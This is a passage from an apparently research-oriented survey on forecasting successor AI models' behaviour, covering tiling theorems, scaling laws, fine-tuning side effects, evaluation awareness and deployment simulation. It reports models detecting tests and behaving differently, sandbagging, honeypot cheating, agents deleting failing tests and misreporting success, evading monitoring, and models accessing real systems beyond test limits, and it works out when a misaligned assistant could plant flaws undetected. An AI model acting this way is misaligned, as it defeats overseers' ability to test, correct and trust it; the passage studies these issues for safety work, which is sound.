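Another approach replaces proof with probability. In 2013, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a system that assigns probabilities to statements, including statements about its own probabilities, but can't determine those probabilities with perfect precision. Like a reflective oracle, it can therefore handle a sentence such as "the system gives this sentence a probability below 50%" without contradicting itself. It assigns the sentence a probability of 50%, because it can't determine whether that probability is slightly above or below 50%. *Self-Reference in Large Language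 Models* (2026) says this approach only partly avoids the obstacle, and itself settles for approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It treats each probability as a market price. A ticket that pays $1 if a statement is true might cost 30 cents today and more tomorrow, as the method finds new proofs. The prices must prevent any trader with a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A logical inductor therefore learns to treat its later prices as more reliable, even when it can't yet predict them, because a trader could otherwise profit from the difference. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, and the known method is far too slow for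 practical use.

### What newer work has added

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the problem also affects the standard logics of knowledge and belief, which game theorists and computer scientists use to model agents. These logics become inconsistent when agents can form sentences about themselves. The paper presents two alternatives that avoid the inconsistency.

In 2025, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport proved that an agent following an early version of updateless decision theory never strictly prefers to modify itself. Such an agent chooses whatever would have looked best given its original beliefs. But the proof assumes that the agent knows every logical consequence of those beliefs, and an agent like that would have no Vingean uncertainty.

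*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* replaces this assumption with logical induction. Let gₜ be the amount by which the agent, in round t, expects modifying itself to be better than its best other action (or zero if it expects no gain). Under certain assumptions about how the agent learns and how its choices in different situations are related, the average of this amount approaches zero:

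(1/T) Σ gₜ → 0.

An average can approach zero even if the agent is badly wrong in rounds 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, because those rounds become increasingly rare. One bad modification could cause a disaster. The theorem also does not show that the agent's original goals were good.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies a more familiar arrangement, in which an automatic check decides whether to accept each update to an AI system. It proves that no check can accept every real improvement and reject every other update. The proof is another diagonal argument, which constructs an update that runs the check on itself and gives the right answer only if the check would reject it. The result still holds if the check uses randomness and is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. As with the halting problem, the proof rules out only a check that works for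 every possible update.

If a check considers a limited number of updates and runs each for a limited time on fixed tests, it can be reliable, but only about the test score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the test score while making the system worse. For example, suppose each update teaches a system one tested task and makes it forget two untested ones. After 50 updates, the system will pass 50 more tests but can do 50 fewer tasks overall.

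*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* points out a more ordinary difficulty that all these results leave unresolved. An agent can prove things about the real world only by assuming how likely various observations are, so its proofs are no more reliable than those assumptions.

### Forecasting later AI models from smaller ones

Developers can't run a model they have not trained, but they can train smaller ones and extrapolate. The quantity they predict best is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A common formula, or scaling law, is

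L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ,

where p is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), d is the amount of training data, and developers estimate the other values from small models. If a is 0.3, for example, ten times as many parameters halve the second term. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted this formula to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with 268 million. The accuracy of the forecasts depended mainly on how thoroughly they had tuned the small models' training settings. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find the pattern. With 64 they could see it, and with 256 it gave accurate forecasts. Small models are more sensitive to their settings, so tuning them poorly can make it look as if size has no regular effect.

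An accurate forecast of a model's loss may not show what the model will be able to do. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) mentions a successful forecast for a 67-billion-parameter model, based on models trained with a thousandth of the computing power, but warns that only larger-scale experiments can show whether such a forecast will work.

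A forecast is more convincing if nobody can adjust it afterwards. On 25 August 2026, *Meta Models* (2026) fixed its forecast for a model with about 535 billion parameters, and left it unchanged as later results came in. The forecast was based on four smaller models and the first 3.84% of the large model's training.

Language models can make such forecasts too. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, collected 682 real training runs and showed each forecaster the first 20% of a run, along with its settings and code. They scored the forecasts by

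skill = 1 − (forecast error / error from repeating the last value).

The best language model scored 0.66 on loss, meaning its errors were typically about a third as large as those from assuming no further change. The best conventional method scored 0.62. The corresponding scores were 0.43 and 0.13 on the much noisier rewards that models earn in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Showing the language model related runs reduced its errors on loss by 39%. But no method could reliably predict which runs would fail, and those are the runs a developer would most like to know about.

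Once a new model exists, its scores on a few benchmarks can help predict its scores on the rest. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) used the scores of 23 to 34 older models to predict benchmark results for newer ones, such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1. The median error was 10 to 25% of the true score when the prediction used one of the new model's scores, and about 1 to 5% when it used ten.

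### Predicting what further training will change

Developers often fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. This can change behaviour unrelated to those examples. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits and measured the effect on the other 23. Training a model to be cooperative made it more willing to help with harmful requests, and training it to claim to be sentient made it more inclined to protect itself.

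They then compared ways of predicting these side effects, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the forecast puts all the effects in the right order and 0 if it is no help. The best method used the effects of the same training on the other models and scored 0.71. The average effect of training on other traits scored 0.58, so much of the change had little to do with the trait being taught. Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.35 from descriptions of the experiment, and the models' predictions about themselves scored 0.24. The models predicted the direction of change correctly 60% of the time, and Claude did so 64% of the time. Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once, so some of the differences between effects may be due to chance.

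A trait's name seems to be a poor guide to the side effects of training a model on it. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on values taken from the document that describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. The similarity between two values' descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with how much training on one affected the other. Comparing the models' internal activity when they applied the values gave a correlation of 0.45.

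Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make a particular fault, such as deception or flattery, significantly more common. They fine-tuned 17 models and tested the forecasts on the five most capable, using datasets not used to build the forecaster. The table shows the probability that a forecaster gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the fault increased than to one where it did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

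| Forecaster | Score |
|---|---|
| The model that is about to be trained | 0.448 |
| Leading AI models | 0.48 to 0.65 |
| How often the fault followed earlier fine-tuning | 0.713 |
| Three leading models shown results from weaker models | 0.72 to 0.76 |
| Purpose-built forecaster | 0.801 |

The purpose-built forecaster uses the fault's past frequency, how often the model already shows it, and an AI's assessment of the dataset. Past frequency alone does well in the table because some faults are much more common than others, but a developer cannot use it to decide which dataset to avoid. Chen and colleagues measured the faults with multiple-choice questions, and a model's answers may not match its behaviour in conversation. Their five "most capable" models were also weaker than the models making the forecasts, so the experiment does not show how well a weak predictor can predict changes in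 a stronger agent.

A forecast can get the direction right and still be far too low. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) predicted that an unintended behaviour would appear in 23.2% of one model's answers after fine-tuning, but the actual figure was 63.4%. Simple searches of the training data had found no risk.

Neither experiment gives much evidence that a model can predict how training will change it. Training a model to predict itself better may not help either, because *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that such training also changes the behaviour the model is supposed to predict. Results from similar models have been a better guide to the effects of training.

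### What a developer can do

If the successor exists, the first step is to run it on tasks with a clear end and an answer that people or simpler software can check. Results from earlier models can help choose the tasks, but only the new model's behaviour can show whether it follows the same pattern. Fine-tuning can have unexpected side effects, so Hunter and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests after every round.

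For tasks that are too long or difficult to check step by step, developers can predict outcomes instead of actions. They might forecast that a new coding agent will finish 80% of its assignments and delete no files it was told to keep. The prediction about files matters because an agent can achieve its main goal in a harmful way.

When a harm is so serious that a forecast is not enough, developers may be able to prove a narrow property of the ordinary software around the agent, for example that a payment system will reject every transfer above $500. Such a proof holds however clever the agent is, as long as the agent has no other way to move the money.

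Developers can increase an agent's powers in stages. An agent that manages a company's purchases might begin by drafting orders for a person to approve, then place orders of up to $50 itself, and later larger ones. Before each stage, the developers write down what they expect to happen, and they continue only if they were right. They should also change the tests periodically, so that updates cannot improve the score while making the agent worse at everything else. But good behaviour with a $50 limit is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with $50 million, because a dishonest agent would have little reason to reveal itself for $50.

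## Testing an AI system in a sandbox it may recognise

A developer who tests a new AI system before release can usually run an exact copy of it but has to simulate the world it will work in. Most of the customers, emails and files in a sandbox are invented. How well the test predicts the system's behaviour after release therefore depends on how closely the sandbox resembles the real world.

*A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes two ways the simulation can fail. A system may mistake a test for real use and still behave differently after release, because the test left something out. For example, a customer-service agent might do well with the polite customers in a test but badly with angry ones after release. Or the system may behave differently because it recognises the test. In the trust game, Alice could rely on her simulation only because the AI could not tell the sandbox from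 the real job.

A system doesn't have to be clever to behave differently in a test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions the Volkswagen cars whose software detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced the exhaust fumes. Engineers planned that deception, but similar behaviour can also arise without anyone planning it. Researchers breeding digital organisms wanted to prevent fast reproduction, so they checked how fast the organisms reproduced during certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and quickly the rest of the time.

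### What a thousand passed tests can show

Kovařík and colleagues use a simple model to work out how informative a perfect test score is. In the model, a company has built a coding assistant and runs it on 1,000 tests. The company will not release the assistant if it is caught planting a security flaw even once. After release, people will use the assistant 10,000 times. Before the tests, the company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is aligned and will always try to write secure code, and a 50% chance that it is misaligned and would like to plant flaws in real use.

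Suppose first that a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of its answers, whatever the situation. Its chance of passing all the tests is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004.

An aligned assistant always passes, so a perfect score lowers the odds that the assistant is misaligned from even to less than 1 in 20,000.

Now suppose that a misaligned assistant always knows whether it is in a test. It writes secure code in all 1,000 tests and can then plant a flaw in each of the 10,000 real uses. An aligned assistant and a misaligned one are both certain to pass, so a perfect score doesn't change the odds that the assistant is misaligned, however many tests are run. The tests still show that the assistant can write secure code, but not that it will do so in real use. They also put no upper limit on its abilities, because a system that recognises a test can do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

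### A system that cannot tell which it is in

If the company makes its tests indistinguishable from real use, a misaligned assistant has to behave the same way in both. Let p be the share of its answers in which it plants a flaw, and suppose it gains one point for each flaw in real use and nothing for anything else. Its expected gain is

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p,

which is the chance of passing the tests multiplied by the number of flaws it will then plant. The best value of p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37% chance of passing, and if it does, it plants about ten flaws. The tests thus catch most misaligned assistants, and the ones that get through do a thousandth of the damage they would do if they could recognise a test. But a perfect score is much weaker evidence than in the first case, because it lowers the chance that the assistant is misaligned only from 50% to 27%.

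Running more tests makes a misaligned assistant more careful but no easier to catch. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the best value of p falls to 1/10,001. The assistant still has a 37% chance of passing, but it plants only about one flaw afterwards.

The assistant may also gain something from being in use even when it behaves. If it gains u points for each honest answer after release, the formula becomes

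p = 1 − (1/(1 − u)) × (1,000/1,001),

or zero if this is negative. It is negative as soon as u reaches a thousandth of a point. Such an assistant would never plant a flaw, because the risk of losing its place would always outweigh the gain. It would remain misaligned, though, and would start planting flaws if it ever became sure that it was not in a test.

### When only some inputs contain a clue

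In practice, a system will sometimes be able to tell whether it is being tested. Kovařík and colleagues consider clues that could occur only in a test or only in real use, and so reveal which one the system is in. A misaligned assistant that sees such a clue behaves well in a test and plants a flaw in real use. When it sees no clue, its best choice depends on how common clues are in tests and in real use. The paper treats this case in general terms, but its assumptions give definite answers for particular numbers.

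Suppose 1% of real uses contain a clue that they are real, and no test does. The assistant then does best to plant flaws only when it sees a clue. It passes every test, however many there are, and plants about 100 flaws in 10,000 real uses. An assistant that planted flaws 1% of the time, whether or not it saw a clue, would plant about as many, but the tests would almost certainly catch it.

Suppose instead that real uses contain no clues, but the assistant can recognise 995 out of every 1,000 tests. An input without a clue is now probably real. Only about five tests can catch the assistant, so it can plant a flaw in 20% of the inputs without a clue and again have a 37% chance of passing. If it passes, it then plants about 2,000 flaws. If the company made 50 of the tests convincing instead of five, the assistant could plant only about 200 flaws for the same chance of passing.

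| A misaligned assistant that... | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Flaws in 10,000 uses if it passes | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| plants flaws 1% of the time regardless | 0.004% | 100 | 0.004% |
| cannot tell tests from real use | 37% | 10 | 27% |
| recognises 99.5% of tests | 37% | 2,000 | 27% |
| recognises 1% of real uses | 100% | 100 | 50% |
| always knows | 100% | 10,000 | 50% |

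These figures also assume that the company notices every flaw. If testers cannot recognise some kind of harm, a misaligned assistant can do it both in tests and in real use, and a perfect score is no evidence that the assistant avoids it. A real company also cannot reject an assistant for a single flaw, because an aligned one will sometimes make honest mistakes.

Kovařík and colleagues offer the model as an illustration and warn against trusting its numbers. No number of tests would make the harm negligible if the assistant can occasionally be sure that it is in real use, though someone who looked only at the second row might conclude otherwise. The model does establish that the number of tests matters less than how well the system can tell them from real use.

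### Measuring evaluation awareness

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a mix of test and real conversations and ask which are which. This measures whether the model can tell them apart when asked, but a model with that ability may never use it unprompted.

Many published figures instead measure how often a model mentions being in a test in the reasoning it writes before answering. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that his organisation, Apollo Research, first saw unprompted cases in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which made such remarks about 1 or 2% of the time. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, OpenAI researchers Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report a rise during one stage of the training of OpenAI's o3. In tests of whether the model would behave well, the share of answers that mentioned such a test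 rose from 2% to 20.6%. This stage was meant only to make the model more capable, and it included no tests of that kind.

The figure depends on the situation as well as on the model. In tests of engineering skill, o3 never mentioned being in a test of its behaviour. In another experiment, when researchers told the model that it was taking a test and that a high score would prevent its release, its remarks about evaluation became more common as training went on. This did not happen when they said that a low score would prevent release. So these counts partly measure how much a model has to gain by thinking about the test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also cite a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues for the general trend that more capable models seem more aware of their situation.

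A model can also recognise a test without saying so. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that most of the open models it examined hardly ever mentioned being in a test, so it looks for signs of recognition in their internal activity. Anthropic similarly has an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity go through each test transcript, and an AI judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this influenced something it did.

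cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives the share of transcripts that scored 6 or more for four recent models:

| Model | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema's complaint is that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether the influence made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A model might decline to send a risky email because it suspects a test, or it might send the email because it assumes that nobody real will receive it. Both would count towards the 43%.

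Other developers' models show the same ability. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, scored the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 at 60% for evaluation awareness. Opus 4.6 sometimes even worked out which benchmark it was taking, according to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026).

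These numbers don't belong on one curve because they were measured differently. The rise from 2% to 20.6% is based on written remarks by one model, the rise from 32% to 43% on internal activity in several models, and the 60% on a different laboratory's scoring system. Both series rise, though, and I know of no comparable series that falls.

### Do models behave better or worse in tests?

The usual worry is that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. Hobbhahn describes experiments that support this. A model secretly misbehaved more when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, and less when they added such awareness.

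OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) looked at how agents respond when they meet a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. It compared each model's decisions in safety tests with its decisions at comparable moments in real use. All six models did worse in the tests.

The researchers then changed what the models knew about the test. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference, and true and false descriptions had opposite effects. The models with the largest gaps also guessed the test's purpose wrongly most often. For example, an agent might ignore a warning halfway through a task if it thinks the test measures whether it finishes the task.

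A smaller experiment from the same month seems to conflict with this result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a honeypot, a test that offers the model an obvious chance to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

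peralice added one line and changed nothing else, so the line very probably caused the drop. But the experiment tested only that line, in a single honeypot, and included no real use. peralice picked the line as the most telling change from an earlier post, and calls the result tentative. Hsu and Arnesen did look at real use, but they could not randomly assign the same situation to a test or to a customer. Developers design safety tests to be difficult, so the real cases may have been easier. Their experiment with descriptions avoids this problem, but it shows only what changes behaviour within tests.

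The findings may conflict less than they seem to. The model can learn from the line about the benchmark both that it is in a test and that the test measures behaviour. Based on OpenAI's results, only the second should matter. A third version of the prompt, with a line about a benchmark that measures speed, would help separate their effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* gives this reading some support. When the open model Qwen3-32B wrote that someone was testing its ability to follow instructions, it complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often than when it wrote that someone was testing its boundaries.

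If that is right, no single correction can turn a test score into a forecast, because the same model could look safer than it is in a test with an obvious moral and more dangerous than it is in one that resembles a programming exam.

### Why a better score is hard to interpret

The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. After Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic and AISI each compared it with newer models, which behaved this way far less. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the newer models were cautious because they knew they were in a test.

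Comparing different kinds of test can help to choose between such explanations. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* compares two OpenAI models, Sol and Astra, and reports that misbehaviour in one honeypot fell from 55.4% for Sol to 0% for Astra. In realistic work settings, Astra did only two or three times better. In simulated coding work, the most serious of three grades of misbehaviour was about half as common as before, and the frequency of the two milder grades barely changed. The post concludes that OpenAI trained away particular faults without fixing their cause, and that nothing else easily explains the pattern. But the same pattern would appear if Astra had become better at recognising honeypots, or if it had really improved at refusing flagrant temptations but less so at everyday honesty. On any of these explanations, a forecast based on the honeypot alone would have been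 far too optimistic.

### Realism against containment

The obvious way to keep a system from recognising a test is to make the test more like real use, but this also makes it harder to contain. For example, an agent that will browse the web after release should have access to the web during testing, where its actions could affect real people.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude acted on real websites in ways nobody intended, during both tests and ordinary work inside the company. In one kind of case it submitted a sensitive form it should not have, and in another it got round a restriction on data that required payment or an access token. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site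 Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that the company has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations.

Earlier incidents were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during hacking tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had left it connected to the real internet.

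It was also hard to find out how often this had happened. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four cases. The fourth was among some transcripts with internet access that the search had missed. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, although Claude was reviewing the same kind of system as itself.

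AISI deliberately left the internet on in its test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in nine of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves the internet on by default in such tests.

Testers want a system to mistake a test for real use, but the misconfigured tests show that it can also mistake the real world for a test. It may then do damage because it thinks nothing is at stake. The incidents show what a model will do if it makes the same mistake after release, when users may well give it tasks that look like exercises. They do not show that a model that attacks a computer it believes to be imaginary would attack one it knew to be real.

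Without the live web, developers have to fill the sandbox with saved pages and invented people. If the agent asks an invented customer an unexpected question, it may get an answer no human would give.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the surroundings were. A request to reconcile two spreadsheets is believable even in a bare folder, while an email that happens to reveal a manager's crimes is suspicious even in a realistic inbox. The study covered open models in one family of scenarios, so the finding may not hold for the strongest systems. If it does, developers can make up for some of the lost realism by using plausible tasks, without reconnecting the sandbox to the internet.

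### METR's view of the evidence

Developers use such tests to support claims about catastrophic harm. Anthropic concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of such harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave its opinion in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

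METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of their training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made METR think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

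The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it did neither. Anthropic's own *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

In METR's reasoning, tests serve a narrower purpose, which is to show that a system is too weak to do great harm. If it is, it matters less whether its good behaviour in the sandbox was sincere. This argument becomes weaker as models become more capable. It also requires an upper limit on what the model can do, which is hard to establish when the model might be deliberately underperforming.

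### Making tests harder to distinguish from real use

Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from real events. After incidents with a new model for long tasks, OpenAI stopped using it internally and turned the failures into tests. It found that changes that improved the model's results on those tests also made it behave more safely in production. This is better evidence than a higher score alone, because OpenAI checked the tests' predictions against real use. But such tests cover only failures that someone has already noticed. Developers can also get realistic inputs by having a new model respond to real past conversations.

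In the model of Kovařík and colleagues, removing the clues from tests is not enough, because a misaligned assistant that is sometimes certain it is in real use can wait until then to misbehave. The company could instead limit the assistant after release to the kinds of input that the tests covered. A coding assistant that handles only short, self-contained functions is easier to test realistically than one with access to a company's entire network, but it is also less useful.

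As AI improves, developers can use more capable models to write more convincing tests, but those models will also be better at noticing what is wrong with a test. Kovařík and colleagues regard it as an open question which effect will be larger.

### Training for consistent behaviour

If a model behaved the same way whether or not it suspected a test, its suspicions would not matter. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. Anthropic asks for it in its document on how Claude should behave. Anthropic allows Claude to point out that a situation looks like a test, but advises it to "behave as if the consequences may be real".

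It is hard to check whether such training has worked, because the check is another test that the system may recognise. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared o3 before and after its later training, which included safety training. They counted how often its reasoning dealt with grading or oversight from outside the scenario, a broader category than mentions of a test of its behaviour.

| Test | Reasoning about grading or oversight | Misbehaviour |
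|---|---|---|
| Falsifying a log | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Underperforming on purpose | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In a third test, with an impossible coding task, the habit barely declined, from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the first row means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or merely stopped writing down its thoughts about the grader. They warn that penalising such thoughts directly could teach a model to hide them.

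Developers can also try to keep a model from learning about tests. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists this as a possible remedy, along with altering the model's internal activity during a test to suppress its awareness of being tested. Suppression may not be enough if the model's behaviour depends more on what it thinks the test is for than on whether it is being tested. A model that no longer suspects a safety test may think it is taking a test of skill, and would then still behave differently from how it would with a customer.

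### Measuring the gap directly

Developers can also accept that tests and real use will differ, and measure by how much. OpenAI has started to track the difference that Hsu and Arnesen found. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes its overall approach, which combines fixed tests, monitoring of real use, and audits in which investigators look for faults.

Outsiders can do some of this too. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success, and in about 2% it seriously evaded monitoring. One agent deleted a test that it could not get to work, then reported that it had converted the set. A developer whose sandbox tests had predicted a rate of 0.1% for the same faults would know that the sandbox tests were flawed.

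Without involving real users, a developer can also run the same test several times with different opening lines, as peralice did, and report how much the results change. If adding a line about a benchmark cuts cheating by four fifths, the score without that line is also hard to trust, because the model may have already guessed some of the same information. If the results don't change, that is more encouraging, though a model that had already recognised the test would not react to being told.

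Measurements from real use come too late for the first release of a model. A developer who assumes that the next model will have the same gap between test and real use as the last one may be wrong, since Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted very differently to the same sentence. Common faults show up within days of a limited release, and the developer can correct the forecast before giving the system more to do. For an act that no model has yet committed outside a sandbox, such as sabotaging its developer's research, there is no real-world rate to compare with the test.

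## Forecasting how often an AI system will misbehave after release

Before releasing a chatbot to millions of people, its developer would like to know how many answers per 100,000 will be harmful or dishonest. Most safety tests cannot measure this rate because their writers deliberately choose difficult questions. A model that fails 5% of the hardest questions might fail one ordinary question in a thousand or one in a million. A more direct method is deployment simulation, in which the new model answers real messages that people sent to an older one.

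### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on OpenAI's own models. It has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking before.
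4. Fix a definition of each kind, and have another AI model, the grader, count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Old conversations are a good stand-in for conversations with the new model's users as long as people keep asking for similar things. But the earlier answers in each conversation come from the old model. The simulation also stops after one new answer, because nobody knows how the user would have replied to it. In early experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

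The study used about 1.3 million conversations from between August 2025 and March 2026 with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow their conversations to be used this way. The sample excluded business accounts, software that connects to the models directly, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts do not cover these uses.

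The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the other nine involve dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or inventing web search results.

For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the team made its forecasts in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, it registered forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new ones on 20 April. People were already using the model by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day. The team later found two errors in the figures it compared the simulation with. Both had made the simulation look better than it was, and the team corrected them in the published results.

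### What the forecasts got right

The simplest question for a release decision is whether a fault will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with an existing OpenAI test, a set of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Both methods cover nine kinds of harmful content. Over three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them (92%), and the existing test in seven (54%).

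The comparison covers only thirteen cases, and three of the existing test's six errors concern extremism. No model had failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change each time. In the ten other cases, the simulation was right nine times and the existing test seven. The simulation also covers kinds of misbehaviour that have no existing test. Across all 20 kinds, it correctly predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes.

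The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close. The 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three models, had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same whether the rate is high or low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

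In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates of each fault. This is less impressive than it looks, because the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2, have a correlation of about 0.87 with the same real rates. Both correlations are high because some faults are a hundred times as common as others, and these differences change little from one model to the next.

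Replayed conversations look like real use to a model. The team showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Exam-style questions and requests to write a file called "solution.py" revealed many of the tests. The real conversations that it mistook for tests were mostly schoolwork or users trying out the model. A model that behaves differently in tests would therefore seldom have a reason to do so in a replay. But the team did not ask GPT-5.2 to tell replayed conversations from live ones, and a model looking for differences might find clues, such as a question about last month's news.

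The simulation can also reveal new faults. One that first appeared in GPT-5.1 was "calculator hacking", in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser but presents this as a search. The team found that using GPT-5.1 to replay GPT-5's conversations would have exposed the fault before release. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common fault, which the team already knew about when it ran the check.

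### Where the forecasts failed

Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were nearly perfect and others were badly wrong. The table shows three of each, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
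| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted that this fault would almost disappear, but it became three times as common, at 21 times the predicted rate.

Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. It was closer for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse. Chance alone would give the simulation a result at least this good about two times in three (p = 0.66). The scoring rule, which the team had chosen in advance, gives most weight to common faults, so the simulation's biggest failure, on fabricated facts, almost exactly cancelled out its biggest success, on lying about tools.

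Williams and colleagues point out that many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the earlier model's rates hard to beat as a forecast. The simulation was closer than the earlier rate in eight of the 11 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in three of the nine where it changed less. Developers care most about the large changes, but they don't know beforehand which rates will change. They also can't trust the simulation whenever it predicts a large change, because it wrongly predicted large falls in both fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

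The simulation did better against the existing test, giving closer estimates for six of nine kinds of harmful content (p = 0.047). The team corrected one of the errors after seeing the results, so it does not count this as a confirmed prediction.

### Imperfect copies and changed conversations

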